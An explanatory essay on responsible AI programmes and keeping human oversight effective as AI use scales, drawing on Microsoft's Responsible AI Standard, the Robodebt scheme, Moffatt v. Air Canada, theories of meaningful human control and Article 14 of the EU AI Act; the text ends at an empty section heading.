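# Responsible AI beyond preventing individual mistakes: keeping human oversight as AI use grows

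## Responsible AI programmes, AI agents and human oversight: the basic terms

A responsible AI programme is the set of rules, roles and routines through which an organisation takes responsibility for the AI systems it builds or uses. A bank that screens loan applications with a statistical model may have one, as may a software company that sells a chatbot or a shop that lets an AI system settle complaints. It usually sets out who may approve a new system, what tests the system must pass, who watches it once it is running and what happens when someone complains. Human oversight is the part of the programme in which people are assigned to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks. Growth in AI use strains this part most, because a company can send an AI system a hundred times as many cases from one month to the next but can seldom expand the staff who watch it as quickly.

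### From published principles to internal rules

The phrase "responsible AI" spread through companies in the second half of the 2010s, at first mostly in lists of principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical principles for AI from companies, governments and other bodies, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. Google and the German software company SAP both published their principles in 2018.

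The lists had much in common. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, fairness or justice in 68, and the avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each. But there was little agreement on what anyone should do about these principles. Jobin and colleagues noted that the documents often mentioned responsible AI but rarely defined responsibility. Some placed the duty on developers, others on designers, "institutions" or the whole industry. They also differed on whether only people could be answerable for what an AI system did, or whether the system could be too.

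An engineer could not learn from such a list what to do differently at work. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) examined this gap and warned that, without practical guidance, a company's claim to responsible AI might be empty. It partly explained the gap by citing the scholar Hagendorff, who had argued that engineers lacked systematic training in ethical questions and the standing to raise them within their firms. By 2019, critics also suspected that companies published principles to avoid regulation.

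Microsoft is one example of a large company that turned its AI principles into rules. By its own account, it set up a committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts in 2017, called Aether, which helped draft the six principles the company adopted in 2018. It then created an Office of Responsible AI to coordinate the work, and in autumn 2019 it introduced the first Responsible AI Standard for internal use. In June 2022 it publicly released the second version, which breaks each principle into goals and each goal into steps that product teams must take (Microsoft, 2022).

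Accountability, for example, is divided into five goals, including impact assessment and human oversight. Before development starts, a team must assess in writing how the system could affect people, organisations and society, and get reviewers to approve the assessment. The team must then review it at least once a year. If the system meets the company's definition of a "Sensitive Use", the team reports it to the Office of Responsible AI, which may add requirements. For human oversight, the team must name the people who will operate, oversee and control the system after release, and test on a near-final version whether they can do this under realistic conditions.

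In the announcement that accompanied the Standard, Microsoft (2022) described several changes to its products. It decided to retire a feature of its face-analysis service that inferred people's emotions, because experts did not agree on what an emotion is or on whether such inferences hold across different groups of people. It also restricted access to a service that can imitate a particular person's voice. Its changes to speech recognition were prompted by an academic study of March 2020, which found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American communities as for white users. Microsoft conceded that its testing before release had not covered enough of the variety in how people speak. This is the company's account of its own programme, but customers can check whether a feature has been removed more easily than whether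 a company follows a list of principles.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems for a living. (Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research.) In the earlier studies, responsible AI depended on individual advocates. Developers came across bias by accident or discussed it in "water cooler conversations", and some employers told them to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". From 2023 onwards, the studies describe specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and internal databases of failures reported by users. Practitioners still complained of too little training, uneven support from their organisations and documentation that nobody was clearly responsible for. Because most of the studies rest on interviews and only two ran a controlled experiment, they are good evidence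 that the work has become a profession but weak evidence on whether the products got better.

### Developer, deployer, overseer and affected person

Microsoft's current statement of its principles, *Principles and approach*, includes the sentence "People should be accountable for AI systems." That answers one of the questions the early lists left open, but it does not specify which people. Four roles need separate names.

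The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the deployer is the one that uses it. A company that writes its own software for sorting job applications is both, but the roles often fall to different firms, each of which knows things the other does not. The developer knows how it trained and tested the system, while the deployer knows its own customers and policies and decides which staff will watch the system and how much time they get. The Standard of 2022 allows for this split. If Microsoft does not control the screens that a customer's staff will use, its teams must give guidance on human oversight to the firm that does.

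The developer may also be several firms. At a London conference panel in September 2026, reported by the legal-news site Mondaq, the company lawyer Sarah Murphy pointed out that a single AI product can use several models. Each model comes from a different provider with its own terms of service, which can change at short notice. The deployer of such a product has one contract but depends on all of these suppliers.

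An overseer is a person an organisation assigns to carry out human oversight. Overseers may work for the developer or the deployer, and may judge single cases or watch the system as a whole. The affected person is the one subject to the result, such as an applicant whom the software ranks low or a customer whose refund it refuses. The Standard also separates these roles by requiring teams to list the people who will use a system's outputs to make decisions and, separately, those who are subject to the decisions. The distinction matters because the affected person has usually had no say in the choice of system and may not know that one is in use. She may also know the fact that shows a decision to be wrong, for instance that the parcel never arrived.

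### Systems that recommend, agents that act

Many AI systems only make recommendations. They produce a score, a ranking or a draft, and nothing happens until a person acts on it. For example, a customer-service program might mark a refund request as probably justified, and an employee would then decide whether to issue the refund.

An AI agent takes actions through software tools, often many in a row, to reach a goal someone has given it. Given a customer's refund request, an agent could read the message, look up the order, compare the dates with the refund policy, send the payment and write to the customer. Microsoft's Browse with Copilot, which carries out tasks on websites for its user, is an AI agent.

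When software only recommends, an employee may catch a mistake before anyone acts on it. When an agent acts by itself, money may have left the account before anyone looks, and the agent may have taken further steps based on the mistake. One of the goals Microsoft set in 2022 applies to systems that "inform decision making by or about people", which describes software that recommends better than software that acts. The company revised the Standard in 2026. Product labels are a poor guide to which kind a buyer is getting, and the London panel warned that a product sold as "agentic" may not be. A more useful test is whether the product can change anything outside itself, such as a payment or a customer's record, without a person taking the last step.

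Discussions of AI oversight often distinguish two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or decide each case before it takes effect. Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey gave the panel the example of contract negotiation, where an agent can prepare the work but a person must sign off before it commits the company to anything. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, a pilot using an aircraft's autopilot does not approve each movement of the controls but can take over at any moment.

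These terms do not have settled meanings. According to Mondaq, Shah called the sign-off arrangement "human in command" and reserved "human in the loop" for a person who works alongside the agent and can redirect it midway. Anyone comparing two companies' policies has to check what each company means by the terms.

In practice the arrangements differ most in how they use people's time. With a person in the loop, every additional case takes some of that person's time. With people on the loop, the number of cases can grow while the number of watchers stays the same, but some mistakes take effect before anyone has seen them. A company can also combine the two for one agent, with sign-off for large payments and supervision for small ones. Neither arrangement guarantees that the person can actually change the outcome, which is the concern of writers on meaningful human control. Shah expected most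 agents in live use to keep a person in the decision for the next six to twelve months, and more of the repeatable work to move to supervision within two to three years. Shah, a consultant, gave no data for this forecast, but the direction is plausible given the working hours that sign-off takes.

### How far use has grown, and the refund example

Official statistics show steady growth in firms' use of AI, from a low base. In the European Union, the share of firms using it rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the EU data portal, data.europa.eu. In the United States, the Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. Kent Applied's tabulation of the answers, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, shows that 17.3% said yes in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. The newest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November,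 is 25.0%, but it is not exactly comparable because the Bureau had by then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, on a presidential order. Use is much higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the Bureau's files that an average of 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees were using AI over the six surveys to early October. Agents are harder to count. Genre and Parpais (2026), in *AI is gaining ground in French firms*, analysed a central-bank survey of French firms with 20 or more employees and found that 67% were using generative AI early in 2026, a high figure partly because it includes experiments. Of those users, 25% had tools in a category that combines agents with coding tools, so at most 25% of them had agents.

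In much of this use, AI still only makes recommendations. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 66% of the American firms that used AI relied on it only to help people with their tasks. It also reports that employees sometimes use AI at work where the firm has not formally adopted it. Some firms do not know whether they use AI. IBTimes UK reported in *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* that 13.9% of businesses gave this answer in the first survey round with the new name. The new name may have confused some of them, but 9.6% had given the same answer in the previous round. An organisation cannot assign an overseer to a system it does not know it has, so it has to resolve this before choosing whether people should be in the loop or on the loop.

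The effect of growth is easier to follow with an invented example. An online retailer buys an AI agent from a software firm and lets it decide refund requests. The agent reads each request, checks the order against the refund policy, and pays or refuses. The software firm is the developer, the retailer is the deployer, and the customers are the affected people. Four of the retailer's employees are the overseers, and each has six hours a day to review what the agent does.

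In the trial, the agent handles 100 requests a day, and a reviewer approves each decision before it takes effect. The agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong, either refusing a customer who was entitled to a refund or paying one who was not. The managers are satisfied with the trial and send the agent all of the company's refund requests, 10,000 a day. The retailer keeps the same four reviewers on the same hours, and the agent's error rate stays at 1%.

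The example assumes that the agent is as accurate at 10,000 requests a day as it was at 100, so that any change in the reviewers' control over it comes from the volume. In practice, the error rate would probably change, because a larger volume includes kinds of request that the trial did not.

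## How responsibility for an AI system differs from preventing its errors

The retailer's managers could respond to 10,000 requests a day by paying the software firm to make the agent more accurate. That would be narrow harm prevention, which aims only to make individual bad outputs or actions rarer or less severe. Other examples are testing before release, giving the agent clearer instructions, capping the size of each payment and fixing known bugs.

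Responsibility for an AI system includes more than preventing its errors. An organisation must decide who is accountable for the system's decisions, which means explaining them to the people they affect and correcting any that are wrong. Somebody must have the authority and the technical means to change the system or switch it off. Somebody must also be able to justify its purpose, including the rule it applies when it makes no errors.

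A company can do well at preventing errors and still fail at the other parts of responsibility. Suppose its AI agent wrongly refuses only one customer in 10,000, and that customer writes three times and gets the same automatic reply. Although the error rate is excellent, nobody at the company has taken responsibility for her case. A company that promptly apologises and compensates customers has also failed to take responsibility if its agent gets a tenth of its decisions wrong, because it should have tested the agent before customers used it.

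### Why a lower error rate is not enough

The argument for aiming beyond error prevention starts from the premise that errors never reach zero. This premise comes from experience rather than proof. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small program does what its specification requires, but the specification or the data may be wrong. If a courier marks a parcel as delivered when it is still in the van, an agent that reasons flawlessly from the order record will refuse the customer a refund they deserve.

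The number of errors also grows with use, because it equals the number of decisions multiplied by the error rate. If a system makes a hundred times as many decisions, its error rate must fall to a hundredth of its previous level to keep the number of errors the same.

| Requests a day | Error rate | Wrong decisions a day | Wrong decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (trial) | 1% | 1 | 365 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 36,500 |
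| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 3,650 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 365 |

If errors are independent, about 37% of days in the trial pass without a wrong decision (0.99^100). At full volume, even with the error rate cut to 0.1%, an error-free day would come about once in 22,000 days, or roughly 60 years. Errors that a manager can treat as occasional events in the trial become a permanent part of the operation at full volume.

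An individual customer is no worse off than in the trial, because her chance of a wrong decision is still 1%. If the rate falls tenfold, her risk is a tenth of what it was in the trial, which is a good reason to improve the agent. But somebody still has to correct the errors, and that work depends on how many there are. If investigating and correcting one wrong decision takes half an hour, 100 a day need 50 hours of work, and the retailer's four reviewers have 24 hours between them. Ten a day need five hours. Preventing errors therefore helps make correcting them feasible, so the two should not be treated as alternatives competing for the same budget.

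The arithmetic so far treats errors as unrelated, but one fault can repeat across many cases. Say the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 60 and nobody updates the agent's copy of the policy. The agent then refuses every customer who writes between day 31 and day 60. An employee who missed the change would make the same mistake, but only in her own share of the cases, and a colleague might correct her. Software has the advantage that a single correction fixes every future case, but someone still has to go back and find the customers already refused.

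Some harms are visible only across many cases. Imagine that the agent's wrong refusals fall mostly on customers in one rural district, where the courier records deliveries badly. Anyone examining one refusal would see an ordinary mistake. Only a comparison between districts would show that the same people keep being wrongly refused, and the overall error rate could stay at 1% throughout.

Finally, some harms come from a system doing what its designers intended. The retailer might instruct the agent to refuse every first request for a small sum, expecting most customers to give up. The agent could follow that instruction without error, and making it more accurate would not help the customers, because the fault lies in the company's instruction.

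If all this is right, an organisation must always have the staff, records and authority to notice what its system is doing, answer to the people affected, and correct both the system and its past decisions. Errors occur every day, so it cannot assemble these afresh for each one. Supporting the first three premises takes little more than multiplication and some knowledge of software. The claims about aggregate harm and harm by design are easier to doubt and need a real case to support them, because an invented retailer can be written to fit the argument.

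### Robodebt: harm from a rule that worked as designed

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated process, known as Robodebt, to recover social security benefits that it believed it had overpaid. The lawyer Raymond Sun remarked in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it was "not technically an AI system". It applied a fixed rule and involved no machine learning. That makes it a clearer test in one respect, because nobody can blame the outcome on a model too complicated to understand.

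The rule compared the earnings that people on benefits reported to the department every fortnight with the tax office's figure for their income over the year. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out, the process divided the yearly figure evenly across the year's fortnights and checked what the person had reported for each fortnight against that average. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

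An invented student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$13,000 in all. She then stops work, receives benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Spreading A$13,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$500 each, so she appears to have A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight in which she earned nothing. Inferences like this were often false even though the division was correct every time. To clear herself, she must produce payslips, possibly from years before, since the scheme reached back to the tax year 2010–11. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. People with casual or seasonal work were also especially exposed.

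Until the process was automated, an officer did a basic investigation before deciding whether to send a letter. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Government to Pay $1.8 Billion Over Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme*, a law firm's account, reports about 20,000 interventions a year at that time. The automated scheme sent letters without that investigation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The department had in effect shifted investigation from its own officers to the people it suspected. They were poorly placed to do it because the letters did not explain the basis of the debt, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*,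 a university commentary.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a class action in the Federal Court of Australia, records that the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It admitted during the case that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging. Some people told the court of serious anxiety and thoughts of suicide, and a mother said her son had killed himself after a demand for a debt he did not owe.

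This strongly supports the premise about harm by design. A team that aimed only to reduce errors could have made sure that the software divided correctly, matched each tax record to the right person and sent each letter to the right address, and the debts would still have been unlawful. Sun took the inquiry's basic message to be that there should have been a human in the loop, which is only partly right because the result would have depended on that person's task. An officer who asked for payslips before sending a letter would have stopped many of the false debts, but an officer told to check that the averaging was correct would have approved them.

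The support for the premise about aggregate harm is weaker. Anyone who compared one student's payslips with her averaged income could see the defect, and Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal saw it repeatedly. The government kept the scheme going despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging, as Justice Beach recounts in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). No single case could reveal that the same flaw affected hundreds of thousands of other files. Someone had to put the cases together, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal cases to senior officials' attention.

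In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. Public criticism led to a pause in January 2017. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded that the system met legal and policy requirements, and it resumed. It stopped only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

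Australia formally had several of the capacities needed under this argument, namely departmental lawyers, a tribunal and an ombudsman. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* records that the inquiry was dismayed that such checks did not hinder the Robodebt scheme. Dishonesty was part of the reason. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people the inquiry had referred to it. It did not send the two cases to prosecutors because it judged that there was not enough evidence admissible in a criminal court. Robodebt should therefore not count as purely a failure of organisation, because no division of duties can fully protect against people who conceal what they know.

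The inquiry found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", a verdict that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Its 57 recommendations include a clear path to review for people subject to automated decisions, publication of the business rules so that outside experts can examine them, and a body with the power to audit such systems. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney doubts that reforms of this kind go far enough. He argues that they protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of harm from automated decisions.

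Correction took years. The 2021 settlement provided A$112 million on top of the government's promise to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected. The judge who approved it saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The inquiry then made thousands more documents public, which gave the claimants grounds to allege that officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. Because the parties settled, the allegation never went to trial. Payments should begin before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, seven years after the averaging stopped.

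### Moffatt v. Air Canada: who answers for a wrong answer

Robodebt involved a government applying an unlawful rule to hundreds of thousands of people. A Canadian dispute over a plane ticket isolates the question of who is answerable, because it involved only one customer, one wrong answer and a few hundred dollars.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site gave the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, applied for the reduction within a week and exchanged emails with the airline through the winter. These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims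 decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. This was a proper response by the standard of narrow harm prevention, since the next customer might then get the right answer. But Moffatt still had no refund, and he did not accept the C$200 coupon the airline offered.

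Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

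The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, carries limited legal weight. In a mailing-list post, the law professor Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) was more impressed and treats it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Rivers, who decided the case, applied the ordinary law of negligence, under which a company that had taken reasonable care might have won. He did not hold that a company must pay for every mistake its software makes. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence about any particular kind of AI.

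Repairing the chatbot protects future customers, while compensating Moffatt addresses what had already happened. A company can easily confuse the two, but an airline could do either without the other. Rivers also did not need to know who had built the chatbot to decide the case. This suggests that a customer wrongly refused by the invented retailer can seek compensation from it, whatever it may later recover from the software firm under their contract.

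Someone inside the company still has to take responsibility for the customer's case. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware argues that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." She holds that the executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design, while a reviewer is responsible only for decisions she is actually able to make. Wilczek is an executive, not a disinterested scholar, but her principle fits both cases. No call-centre worker chose income averaging, and the representative who wrote to Moffatt may have had no authority to pay.

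### Objections to the distinction

Harm prevention can cover responsibility if "harm" is defined broadly enough to include unlawful debts and withheld refunds. A company that takes such harms seriously will look for bad rules and compensate its customers without a separate idea of responsibility. Much of any disagreement here is about words, since anyone who uses "harm" so broadly can accept the whole argument. But organisations tend to count the harms they can measure. In the 2021 settlement, roughly 52,000 people who had received unlawful demands but paid nothing got no money, because in the judge's view they had suffered no economic loss. They did benefit from the court's declaration that such debts were invalid. A programme that recorded only financial losses would have missed these people, although the state had accused them of owing money on a basis it could not defend. The broad definition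 therefore works only if someone keeps looking for harms that have not been counted, which goes beyond reducing errors.

A stronger complaint is that "responsible AI" is too vague to fail a test, which makes it useful for public relations. This is largely true of the principles published in the 2010s, since a firm that promises fairness and transparency without further detail cannot easily break its promise. But firms can make their promises specific. The retailer could state who may suspend the refund agent, how soon a wrongly refused customer will be paid, and that after any repair it will search past decisions for others affected by the same fault. Each statement could turn out to be false. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make put it more bluntly to ITPro, saying of any important use of AI, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." Even a precise commitment can be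 empty, as the Ombudsman's clearance of Robodebt illustrates, so the test has to be whether the arrangement changes outcomes. Until a company offers evidence that it does, outsiders have good reason to read its claim to responsible AI as advertising.

Others worry that, because staff and attention are limited, a programme that pursues every value on a long list may neglect the few failures that could kill people or cause irreversible damage. This concern is valid, and the argument from refunds doesn't address it, since a wrong refund is cheap and easy to undo. The ability to correct errors afterwards is worth much less when the harm is irreversible. Justice Beach wrote of Robodebt's victims that no monetary compensation could ever be adequate. The sensible response is to rank the work by the severity and reversibility of the possible harm, and to concentrate on prevention where correction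 would come too late. Some of the wider agenda would still rank high. A lengthy annual statement of values is much easier to give up than a person with the authority and means to stop a system, who is as useful against a catastrophe as against a run of bad refunds, and probably more so.

A company has to judge the value of human oversight before it knows what will go wrong. Months without an intervention are therefore weak evidence that overseers are useless, just as years without a fire are weak evidence that a smoke alarm is useless. This is a problem for the objection that oversight has value only through the harm it prevents, so a company should remove its overseers if it could show that they never improved an outcome. The objection is right, however, that human review deserves no credit when reviewers approve whatever they see.

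It is harder to settle whether people are owed an answer even when it prevents nothing. Some Robodebt recipients turned out, after a proper calculation, to owe at least as much as the government had taken from them, so the averaging had cost them no money. The judge in 2021 nevertheless called it fundamental that a debt have a proper basis in law before the state asserts it, and that standard applies to them too. The 2026 settlement goes part of the way, offering them A$1,000 if they can show that the demand itself caused them loss. This suggests that a person can have a legitimate complaint about how an organisation reached a correct decision, though it doesn't prove that oversight is valuable in itself. For the refund agent, the two views would justify nearly the same spending, but they differ when the agent rightly refuses a customer and she writes to ask why. If only prevention matters,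 the retailer should reply when doing so might uncover or avert an error, whereas if it must also answer for its decisions, it owes her a reply in any case.

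## What makes human control meaningful

The retailer could try to take responsibility for its refund agent by having an employee approve every decision. Its four reviewers work a combined 24 hours a day, which would give each of 10,000 requests just under nine seconds. In the trial, the same hours allowed more than 14 minutes per request. A human is in the loop in both cases, but if an employee with nine seconds could not change the outcome, the company's oversight is only nominal.

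The alternative is usually called "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force, but nobody had worked out in detail what made control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to develop that theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They pointed out that a person can be in the loop and control very little, for instance if she only presses a button when a light comes on. She may also lack control, even if she can affect the result, because she misjudges what the system can do.

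### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the decision process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who cannot go into the street to help someone fails the test of responding to reasons, because his phobia overrides a reason he recognises. A victim of brainwashing does respond to reasons, but the process is not his own because the reasons are somebody else's. An automated system can form part of how people decide and act, so the same two tests can apply to it.

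Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. To make this precise, the two philosophers borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. Suppose the retailer wants to refund customers whose parcels never came. When a customer reports a missing parcel, the agent tracks that reason if two statements are true:

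- If the parcel had not arrived, the agent would pay.
- If the parcel had arrived, the agent would refuse.

A low error rate does not establish either statement. One of the paper's examples is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A refund agent that relies on the courier's delivery scan has the same defect, since it is right only when the scan is. Robodebt's averaging had it too, since it was reliable only for people with steady earnings. The two statements can have exceptions. The account allows for probabilistic systems, and how reliable they must be depends on the purpose.

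A system can track the reasons of designers, managers or lawmakers and still be bad, because their reasons may be bad. If the retailer tells its agent to refuse every first request for a small sum and the agent does so, the agent tracks the managers' reasons exactly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence, holding that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has meaningful control over it and is culpable for that reason. They also concede that deciding whose reasons are relevant takes moral judgement. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is under control.

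Under the tracing condition, the system's conduct must be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Responsibility is traced as it is for a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. People can likewise control an automated system through an earlier decision, without approving each case or being nearby.

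The same person must understand both things. In one of the paper's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody intends misuse, yet the result is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Such a gap could easily arise at the refund company. The software firm's engineers might know that the agent handles missing courier scans badly but assume that the retailer checks those cases by hand. The retailer's manager might know that he answers for refunds but assume that the agent asks the courier.

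### What an overseer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a system and the people around it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focused instead on the individual overseer. They treated reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argued that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

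Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button. For software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report the problem. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as real.

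Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to do the job, though not necessarily everything. This includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how one could intervene and what effect that would have.

An overseer has self-control if she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it through. Drugs or lack of sleep can take it away, and so can the work itself. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight is ineffective even if the overseer is conscientious.

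An overseer has fitting intentions when she wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could use power, knowledge and self-control to disadvantage applicants of colour. A more ordinary problem is a conflict of roles, as when a company asks a recruiter both to prevent unfairness and to invite only the candidates who look strongest. Accountability can also backfire, because an overseer who must file a report each time she overrides the system may stop overriding it.

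Philosophers commonly require causal power, knowledge and self-control for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues reduce effectiveness to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The requirement of fitting intentions separates their account from that of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack has meaningful control on the older account but would be an ineffective overseer on the newer one. The difference is easy to miss because Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. It matters to a company whenever the fault lies in its own policy. The retailer that refuses small claims on purpose controls its agent very well but has no one who wants to protect the customers.

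Twenty researchers have since tried to turn such conditions into something an organisation can check. Their paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), draws on a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that oversight does not arise by itself, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them.

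In this framework, monitoring has three preconditions: the relevant information must be available to the overseer, she must be able to notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. Suppose a courier's scan shows a parcel as delivered an hour before the van reached the village. The reviewer's screen has to show both the scan time and the van's route. She then has to spot the discrepancy among everything else on the screen and read it as a sign that the parcel never came, rather than that the clock was set wrong. Separating the preconditions is more useful than a general demand for knowledge because the failures have different remedies. A clearer screen helps a reviewer who overlooks the scan time, but it doesn't help if the retailer never receives the van's route.

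An overseer can intervene only if two conditions are met. She must be capable of acting, which requires authority, skills, willingness, a grasp of the situation and coordination with colleagues. A suitable intervention must also be feasible, meaning that it exists, addresses the risk and does not require too much time, effort or money in the circumstances.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Oversight can meet the conditions of Sterz and colleagues without meeting this standard. If a system happens never to fail, an alert, well-informed overseer satisfies all the conditions but prevents no harm. Results are better evidence, but a company can check the conditions before anything has gone wrong.

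### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring but probably not a shop's refund agent. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024. That text lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

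| What overseers must be able to do | Conditions this serves, according to Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny | Epistemic access, self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
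| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | Causal power, self-control |

Article 26(2) adds a duty for deployers, who must give the work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Sterz and colleagues found the list in Article 14 uneven. The stop button is concrete, while "understanding" the system's limits could mean almost anything. The list also covers the system's output but never mentions its input. A reviewer at the retailer could correctly interpret the agent's "refused: parcel delivered" without knowing that "delivered" came from a faulty scan. Intentions hardly appear because the law regulates what people do, although the penalties give companies a motive to comply. Technical standards should eventually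 add some detail, but in a dispute a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to the leasing industry's trade body, Leaseurope. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that delays to the technical standards and to the national bodies responsible for the rules had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Article 14 is not binding until the new dates, so a company that already claims to meet it is making a voluntary promise.

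### Three people at the refund company

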